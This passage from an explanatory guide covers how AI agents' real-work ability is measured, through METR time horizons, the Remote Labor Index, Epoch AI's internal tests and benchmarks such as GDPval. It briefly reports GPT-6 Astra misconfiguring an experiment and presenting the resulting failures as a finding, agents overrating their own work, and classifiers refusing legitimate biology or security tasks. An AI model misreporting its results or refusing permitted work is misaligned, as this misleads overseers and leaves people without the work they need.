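Lost requirements are harder to notice, because the work that remains may be flawless. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) had teams of coding agents fix software problems while following a set procedure. GPT-6.1 Sol's teams completed the procedure in 78.4% of runs but fixed the problem in only 35.2%. Some tasks also specified which files the change had to cover. Agents using the newest models failed this requirement 34 times, each time by leaving required files unchanged. Reading the final report for mistakes won't reveal an omission like this, so someone has to compare the report line by line with the client's original request, including the sentence that asked for cargo bicycles separately.

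Duplicate work suggests that agents don't know what the others have decided. When Cursor's older system tried to copy SQLite with Grok 4.5, it produced three separate packages for handling database queries and more than 70,000 conflicting edits before Lin's team paused it. The newer system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. If two agents on the bicycle report each build a table of market shares, the text may quote one table while the chart shows the other.

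The most dangerous sign is a guess that later stages treat as fact. In Le and Huynh's pipeline, one small model wrote out the line of code it suspected, and 91% of the time no line in the program matched it exactly. Software then substituted the most similar real line, which was the right one in 84% of cases. The model that wrote the explanation received that line with little indication of how uncertain it was, so it could confidently explain the wrong line. The same can happen with an estimate of German bicycle sales. The search agent finds "roughly 2 million, excluding online shops", the table lists 2,000,000, and the report gives a market share to one decimal place. To prevent this, every stage needs to pass on each figure's source, definition and uncertainty, and the writing agent needs instructions to stop if any of them is missing.

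## Measure how long a task the system can finish

A firm with hundreds of different jobs can't test each one stage by stage, so a rough figure for the size of job a system can usually finish would help the firm decide where to start. The best-known such figure is the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced it in March 2025. The time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can keep running. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than people.

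### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, set out the method:

1. Collect tasks that take people anywhere from a second to many hours, each with a program that marks the result.
2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks, and time them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
3. Run the model on every task several times without help, and record how often it succeeds.
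4. Fit a curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task, with length on a logarithmic scale.
5. Read off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the 50% and 80% horizons.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
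| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing share trades 30 times faster |

The people had about five years' experience on average, and their attempts totaled 2,529 hours. For tasks without usable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

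The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length and *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. The curve then has a slope of about 0.86 and predicts success on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

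A system with a 50% success rate at a given task length may still succeed consistently at some tasks of that length and fail consistently at others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task in METR's sense is like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour problems in a row don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

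### From one hour to 27

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these values for a set of 228 tasks:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
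| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction. By May, the test had too few hard tasks, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. No task was longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work, since having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours.

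METR published results on new, harder tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models did worse on new tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

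In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. Over the following 20 months it grew from one hour to 27, or one doubling every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than one every 3.6 months, though the tasks changed in between. Small differences like this matter for forecasts because a doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten over a year, while one of 4.2 months multiplies it by seven.

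### From half the time to almost every time

An employer seldom wants work that is right half the time. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate the horizon at higher success rates. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

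*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

With a 27-hour horizon, the model completes 50% of 27-hour tasks, 71% of tasks half as long and 25% of tasks twice as long. The horizon at any success rate *p* is *h* × log₂(1/*p*), where *h* is the horizon at 50%. This gives about 8.7 hours at 80% and about 23 minutes at 99%.

METR's own 80% values are much lower than this model predicts. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original pair for GPT-5, and METR published similar pairs for later models:

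| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon from METR's curve | 80% horizon from a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min |

If a system failed at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was roughly a fifth, and for the two Claude models it was about a tenth.

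The main reason is probably that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task near its horizon, it would succeed in all six runs on only one task in 64, but it did so on about a third of them. In a mix of easy and hopeless tasks, the hopeless ones cause failures early and the easy ones make success decline slowly after that, a pattern that a constant failure rate can't produce.

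Errors in the human times explain part of the mismatch. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that these errors lower the 80% horizon and, for the strongest models, raise the 50% horizon. After a rough correction, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was still five to six times its 80% horizon with all four curves METR used, whereas a constant failure rate would make it three times as long.

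The two approaches can be hard to tell apart on other tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to models' results on mathematical programming problems. Both gave much the same ranking of models and horizons of a similar size. Ord's model is therefore a useful first estimate, but it is probably too optimistic for a firm that needs high reliability. Here is what a 27-hour horizon would mean under three assumptions:

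| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic, 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% one | Logistic, 80% horizon a tenth of the 50% one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | under a minute |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. A firm that needs 99% reliability should count errors on its own task, since no published horizon can give the error rate for that task.

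### How much the figures depend on the analysis

Opus 4.6 sometimes failed at very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. With no tasks longer than 30 hours, the data did little to constrain where the curve crossed. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

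The choice of tasks matters even more, because a model's horizon can depend on a few tasks that happen to suit it. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the model was simply very good at a handful of public research-engineering tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. METR ignores failed human attempts when estimating a task's length, and accounting for them raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour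 horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This makes sense, because multiplying all horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate. But METR might have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and the measured trend slower than the true one. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

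Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the logarithmic scale. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to all 26 AI systems at once. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's.

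This supports Lewis's argument that minutes aren't equal units of capability, and it makes some of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of 2024 look less impressive. It has less effect on the 50% horizons of recent models, which are well past 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their data end in May 2026, so we can't tell from them whether the new, longer tasks contain another flat stretch. The 99% horizons in the table above mostly fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where a slight improvement in a model could lengthen the horizon a lot.

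### Tidy tasks and unfamiliar workers

METR's tasks are tidier than most work because each comes with complete instructions and an automatic test of success, and none involves dealing with other people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large fraction of office workers, which is much more than tests on such tasks can show.

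Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved over time at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. This is good evidence that progress isn't confined to tidy tasks, though even METR's messier tasks are tidy compared with office work. In later work, METR found that performance was substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by factors of ten or more. On freelance projects, the length of a job doesn't predict whether AI will succeed.

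The people METR times are also new to the task, as a freelancer or a new employee would be. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make a small set of changes to METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. If the same ratio holds more widely, a 27-hour task on METR's scale would take someone who knows the project between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. The bicycle maker's experienced analyst may write a market report in six hours when a newcomer would need a week, and the newcomer's week is the time comparable to METR's figure.

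### The gap between METR's chart and work inside the laboratories

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam criticized the chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He compared forecasts based on it with data on how researchers at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The forecasts extend METR's measurements to newer models using those models' scores on Epoch AI's combined index. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models on 1 September, the forecast was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

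The larger ratios are mostly due to the forecast being too high. It gives 26.7 hours at 80% success in September, but METR's tests in November found at most 27 hours at 50% success. METR's 80% figure must be lower, perhaps between 2.7 and 8.7 hours on the assumptions in the earlier table. That is 13 to 43 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The ratio of 33 lies within this range, so a better forecast would not eliminate the gap.

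But the two horizons measure different things. Naam's figures for OpenAI come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November. An earlier post in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how the company measured success up to the summer:

| | METR | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set, all of which a person has completed or an expert has vetted | Whatever researchers ask agents to do |
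| Human time | Mostly from timing people new to the task | An estimate of how long a person would take |
| Success | An automatic test, with a search for cheating | The verdict of an AI classifier, leaving out uncertain cases |
| Help during the task | None | Researchers can step in |

Some of these differences make OpenAI's horizon shorter. If its time estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, they will be several times lower than METR's for the same work. Where assisted successes count, they make the horizon longer. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one intervention.

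The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from the November post that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours but within the 1.5 to 5.4 hours that METR's figure might represent for people who know the project. Familiarity alone could therefore explain the whole gap at 50%, though nobody has timed people with and without it on OpenAI's tasks.

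Requests that fail whatever their length reduce an 80% horizon by a much larger factor than a 50% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours on METR's tasks, and 15% of the requests in an office are impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the model has to complete 94% of the feasible ones. Its 80% horizon drops to about an hour, while its 50% horizon drops only to 18 hours. Impossible tasks, which Naam discusses among the objections in an addendum, could account for a good part of the ratio of 33.

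Real differences in ability also contribute. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. Limiting a system to short tasks won't raise its overall success rate to 80% if it does this badly at one common kind of work.

Naam also points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is weaker evidence of slow progress than it looks because, according to OpenAI, its researchers increasingly give agents longer and higher-level work. If they assign harder tasks as soon as the agents improve, the success rate can stay the same while the agents accomplish much more. METR avoids this problem by giving each model the same tasks, but those are test tasks rather than work that someone needed done.

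Google's 9 minutes is close to OpenAI's 12, but the two figures support each other only if the companies define tasks, human time and success in the same way. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, although some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. These findings fit Naam's picture of day-to-day research better than they fit a forecast of agents that reliably finish several days' work alone.

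Naam is right that METR's horizon is not the length of an ordinary job that a system can do unsupervised. But most of the ratio of 33 could come from the choice of tasks and workers, so it doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong by that much. In September OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that could, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An internal 80% horizon of 12 minutes is consistent with that claim, because an agent can sometimes finish a three-day task with guidance and still fail at one short request in five.

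### Measure the horizon on the firm's own jobs

A firm can avoid most of these problems by drawing its own curve. It needs past jobs of several lengths, timed by the employees who normally do them, and it should include the badly worded requests. Any run in which someone had to help counts as a failure. Here are some invented results for the bicycle maker:

| Time for the firm's own staff | Jobs tried | Done correctly without help |
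|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20 | 19 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 16 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 12 |
| 16 hours | 20 | 7 |

The 80% horizon is one hour. The 50% horizon lies between 4 and 16 hours, and a straight line between the results at those two lengths, plotted on a logarithmic time scale, puts it at about seven. These values are rough because there were only 20 jobs of each length, and 16 successes out of 20 is consistent with a true success rate from 56% to 94%. Before using the curve, the firm should check which jobs failed. If all four failures at one hour involved data from the same supplier, the type of job is a better guide to whether the system will succeed than its length.

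The success rate to look for on the curve depends on how long the system's work takes to check. Suppose a market report takes an analyst six hours to write and half an hour to check reliably, and the system gets it right half the time. Trying the system first takes the analyst an average of 3.5 hours, because the check is always needed and there is a 50% chance of having to write the report as well. If checking takes four hours, the average rises to seven, which is an hour longer than writing the report from the start.

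## Judge finished work by the standard of a client or employer

For a market report, "right" means that the person who ordered it would accept it. No program can reliably mark that, so a test needs real commissions and people qualified to judge them:

1. Choose several jobs that the firm has already paid someone to do. Collect the brief, the files that came with it and the version that the client accepted.
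2. Add what a new employee would receive, such as the style guide, and take out anything that gives away the result.
3. Decide who will judge. The accepted version sets the standard, so a small flaw that the client tolerated in it can't count against the AI's version.
4. Give the agent the software, time and money that the job needs, and let it finish without help.
5. Have a qualified person open every file in the program that the client would use, and decide whether to accept the work as it stands. A second person should judge it separately.
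6. Write down why each rejected job failed and how long the judging took.

Old jobs are convenient tests, but the web may now contain the answers. Brand and Burnham (2026) found in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that about 5% of the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval test are written as if a past date were still in the future. One calls for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened. A bicycle maker that reuses its 2024 report on Germany as a test would have to keep the agent away from sales figures published since then.

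### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) applies much the same procedure to freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with the data company Scale AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding many, the team had 240 in 23 fields, including animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio production, architecture and data analysis.

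Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 29 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. All but ten of the projects are secret.

Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's. Each passes the agent's work only if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

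The raters agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems because nearly every project failed. Two raters who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. When asked the harder question of which of two AI versions was better, the raters agreed 57% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement about acceptance to fall as AI work improves. In 2025, many faults were so obvious that raters needed only 11 minutes on average to reach a judgement.

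The researchers also rechecked every pass, so the 2025 scores are unlikely to be too high. They rejudged a sample of 50 projects to look for unfair rejections and found none. But a sample that small can't rule out that as many as 5.8% of rejections were wrong, in which case a measured rate of 2.5% could really be about 8%. Epoch AI's reviewers have neither endorsed nor faulted the benchmark, which they label "Not enough info" in *Remote Labor Index*.

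The automation rate covers only some freelance fields, so it is not the share of all freelance work that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related fields because AI could already do many of those projects, and including them would have raised the rate. They also left out tutoring, project management and other work that involves dealing with clients or a team. Including these would probably have lowered it.

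### The rise from 2.5% to 15.8%

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three newer models, which all beat every earlier system:

| System | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Manus, the best system at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 4.2% |
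| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

Early reports such as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covers only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. Counting the other 22 as failures gives 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% is 38 successes in 240, three more than in the first count. With only 240 projects, the true rate could be from about 12% to 21%. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out after these tests.

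A pass rate near zero can't show whether one failed attempt is better than another, so Mazeika and colleagues also had people compare pairs of AI attempts at the same project. They turned the results into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players, with the professionals fixed at 1,000. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Manus scored 509 in 2025, so the odds were about 17 to 1 against it in a comparison with a professional. The few projects it completed were also cheaper than average, making up 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of their total price.

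The July models had far more resources than the systems tested in 2025. Scale AI's standard set-up in 2025 stopped after an hour, and the average attempt cost $2.34. In July each agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor if the project needed one. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 ran in Codex. All of them had an added tool that let them click and type in ordinary programs.

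The July set-up also had a worker-critic loop, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. One agent, the worker, does the job. A separate agent, the critic, inspects the result as a demanding client would, by opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing them with the brief. The worker revises until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. In the bicycle report, a critic might open the sales chart, notice that the axis has no units, and send it back. The Center for AI Safety found that the loop improved results but does not say by how much.

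It is therefore hard to tell how much of the rise came from better models, though the scores suggest that much of it did. Brand and Burnham warned in February that the earliest tests probably understated what the models could do, since the agents had little time and little suitable software. But the RLI team had already extended the time limit and installed more programs when it tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. The three July models also had similar set-ups, yet their rates ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%.

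Fable 5 isn't necessarily cheap at this success rate. If every attempt used the full $150, each accepted project would cost about $950, compared with the professionals' average of $633. The real figure is lower because most projects finished without reaching the limit, but the client also has to pay someone to find the one acceptable project in six.

### What the raters rejected

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons raters gave in about 400 judgements of the 2025 systems. A piece of work could have several faults.

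| Fault | Share of AI deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | An 8-second video in place of an 8-minute one |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistent | 14.8% | A house that changes appearance from one view to the next |

The successes were mostly sound and image work, such as creating effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and making advertisements with generated pictures. Agents also did well at writing reports and programming interactive charts.

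By July 2026, the faults were less obvious. The Center for AI Safety describes three projects in detail and judges that a client would have rejected Fable 5's version of each.

A client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut (roughly rectangular) stone and wanted to see it with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval). The input was a photograph with a table of specifications, and the client needed an updated 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose gold and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but closer inspection showed that the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. Someone has to redo them before a jeweller makes the ring from the 3D model.

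A tree-care company wanted an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds to fit a recorded voice-over, which was the only input. The agent had to invent every scene, explain the company's process and make the brand seem trustworthy. The newer models' animations were smoother and matched the sound better. The Center for AI Safety doesn't name a particular fault in Fable 5's version. Raters judge a video as a whole, so it can fail even when there is no single error to correct.

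**The floor plan.** This project had many more parts. From a scanned plan of an apartment, photographs and measurements, the client wanted:

- three designs for the bathroom, each with at least three rendered views and a sheet of materials, plus the 3D files
- six furniture layouts, one of them marked as the final choice
- separate plans of the lighting, toilet installation, electrical equipment and floor finishes for that choice
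- a clean tracing of the original plan for use in drafting software

The scanned plan was metric, but the furniture layouts had to be in feet and inches. A freelancer reported that the whole job took 22 hours. The newer AI models drew more accurate plans and more detailed 3D models than their predecessors, and Fable 5 did best.

GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A client could not use the picture to see the same room from the doorway, and a builder could not take measurements from it. The project also tests whether work stays consistent between stages, because a wall that moves in the tracing has to move in every layout and view.

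### Longer projects were no harder

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professionals, the success rate did not fall as the projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. Time horizons are calculated on the assumption that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. On a typical METR curve, the odds of success fall about sevenfold when a task becomes ten times as long. A fall that steep should be visible even with only 38 successes.

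Whether current models can do a job depends more on the kind of work than on how long it takes a person. Transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a skilled person, but current models fail at them. Models can finish in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours. The freelancers reported their own hours, and 16% of projects have no reported time, but the times closely track the prices, so they are unlikely to be guesses.

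Length may still matter within one type of work, as it does in programming, so the bicycle maker should sort its jobs by type before length. A six-hour analysis of clean sales tables may be a better first job for the agent than a 20-minute correction to a product video's soundtrack.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

A freelancer usually receives a complete brief, but an employee has to find some of the context. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own work. The idea came from an earlier Epoch AI trial, *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave agents tasks from his own job. The agents failed all of the tasks.

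The larger test, as Mantell and Stewart describe it, had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Six models each got their own workspace and Google account, with about as much context as a new employee would have. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch AI graded work by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra against a rubric of the requirements that an employee's work has to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that each model met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted the same work.

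A score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, because a model can earn most of its points on the easier requirements. Here is an invented rubric for the bicycle report that gives the same score:

| Part of the report | Requirements | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Format, length and house style | 5 | 5 |
| Calculations and charts | 5 | 5 |
| Sources and definitions | 4 | 2 |
| The recommendation and the reasons for it | 6 | 1 |
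| **Total** | **20** | **13 (65%)** |

The client ordered the report for its recommendation, which is the part that failed. Correcting it could take longer than producing the other parts did, because a sound recommendation may need different data and new calculations and charts.

GPT-6 Astra made this kind of error in a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The rest of the work may have been competent, but this one setting spoiled the data and the conclusion. An editor who read only the write-up could easily have believed the conclusion.

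Fable 5.1 had trouble with house style, even though Epoch AI gave it many examples of its graphics. The model crowded so much information into one graph that readers would have struggled to understand it. A human designer with the same task drew a clean, simple chart. Models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. For instance, they suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

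*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on its index of general capabilities. The test used only eleven tasks from a single research group, and another employer might be easier to satisfy. But the people who set the standard also do this work for a living, so the test is close to the decision a manager has to make.

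One kind of task, basic charting, did reach the standard. Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed charting from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful, but it also keeps the average score down. The RLI's exclusion of writing projects has the same effect. To track its progress, a firm should therefore also count the tasks its staff no longer do by hand.

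### Why other tests give such different scores

Other tests of professional work have top scores ranging from below 20% to above 70%:

| Test | Work | What counts as success | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | 240 real freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | People judge it at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a client | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks devised by experts in 44 occupations | Experts prefer it to a professional's version or call a tie | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 |
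| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | An AI judge checks it against a list of facts | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to software projects | The project's maintainer would merge the change | 49.1%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
| GDPx | 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields | Depends on the field; all-or-nothing in law and finance | 19.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |

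In a typical GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quotation from a price list and find the relevant international standards on the web. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to a human professional's in 60% of tasks and rated the two equal in 14%. Brand and Burnham thought Claude Opus 4.6 might do even better, because it had clearly beaten GPT-5.2 on another organisation's version of the test.

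GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at a high reasoning setting but only 2.5% on the RLI. The method of judging explains little of this gap, because in both, people decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Task length doesn't explain it well either. GDPval's tasks take a professional seven hours on average, compared with 29 for the RLI's, but longer RLI projects were no harder than shorter ones.

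The main difference is probably the kind of work. GDPval tasks, like the bicycle report, are mostly research and writing, and they usually produce a document or spreadsheet. A film to advertise the bicycle would be more like an RLI project. Those mostly produce videos, sound files, drawings or 3D models, so the agent has to operate design software and check the result by looking or listening. The 2.5% result may also slightly understate what GPT-5.2 can do, because it predates the July set-up.

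Some tests have low scores because their designers looked for hard tasks. APEX-Agents used language models to make its tasks more difficult and filled the agent's folders with duplicate files and unrelated projects. The tasks take an expert about two hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 30% of them. Brand and Burnham don't know whether the tasks still represent ordinary work in the professions the test covers.

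GDPx is a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write that they chose fields where the strongest models should be most valuable, such as chip design, biology, law and trading. The best model scored 12% when they released the test on 1 November. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%.

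Some of the remaining failures are refusals, because developers add classifiers that block requests they consider dangerous. Kan and colleagues also publish a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks, which classifiers sometimes block. The second ranking is better for comparing ability, but a biology company needs the full one, because a refusal leaves its work undone.

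Kan and colleagues also object to the choice of fields in two broader tests, GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam*. That choice follows each field's share of the economy or an official classification of occupations, while the benefits of AI are concentrated in a few fields. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to track the strongest models. A firm that wants to know what work it can hand over should use its own mix of jobs instead of either approach.

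FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, applies the employer's standard to software. A maintainer, the person responsible for a project's code, can reject a change that passes every automatic test, for example because it repeats existing code or will be hard for others to modify. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with the model. If this result carried over to a firm's own projects, a maintainer would have to send back about half of the model's changes.

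The tests also differ from ordinary work in how much the agent knows and whether it can ask questions. In the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents, the agent receives one prompt and hands in its work without any conversation. The 2025 instructions for the RLI told agents not to ask questions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as able to ask a question when the answer could change the outcome and continue with other parts of the job while it waits, but a test that forbids questions can't measure this ability. In the bicycle report, asking whether "sales" means shipments or purchases by riders could keep the agent from basing the whole report on the wrong figures.

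However, the RLI and GDPval make the work easier by giving the agent exactly the files it needs. An employee has to find those files among many others and know the firm's policies and strategy. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even agents with near-perfect scores on these tests would change jobs rather than replace them. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

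### AI judges pass too much

Human judging is slow and expensive, especially when a project contains dozens of files, so it is tempting to have a model do it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both versions in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set its pass mark so that its overall pass rate for four older systems matched the rate from human raters. They then used it on two newer models:

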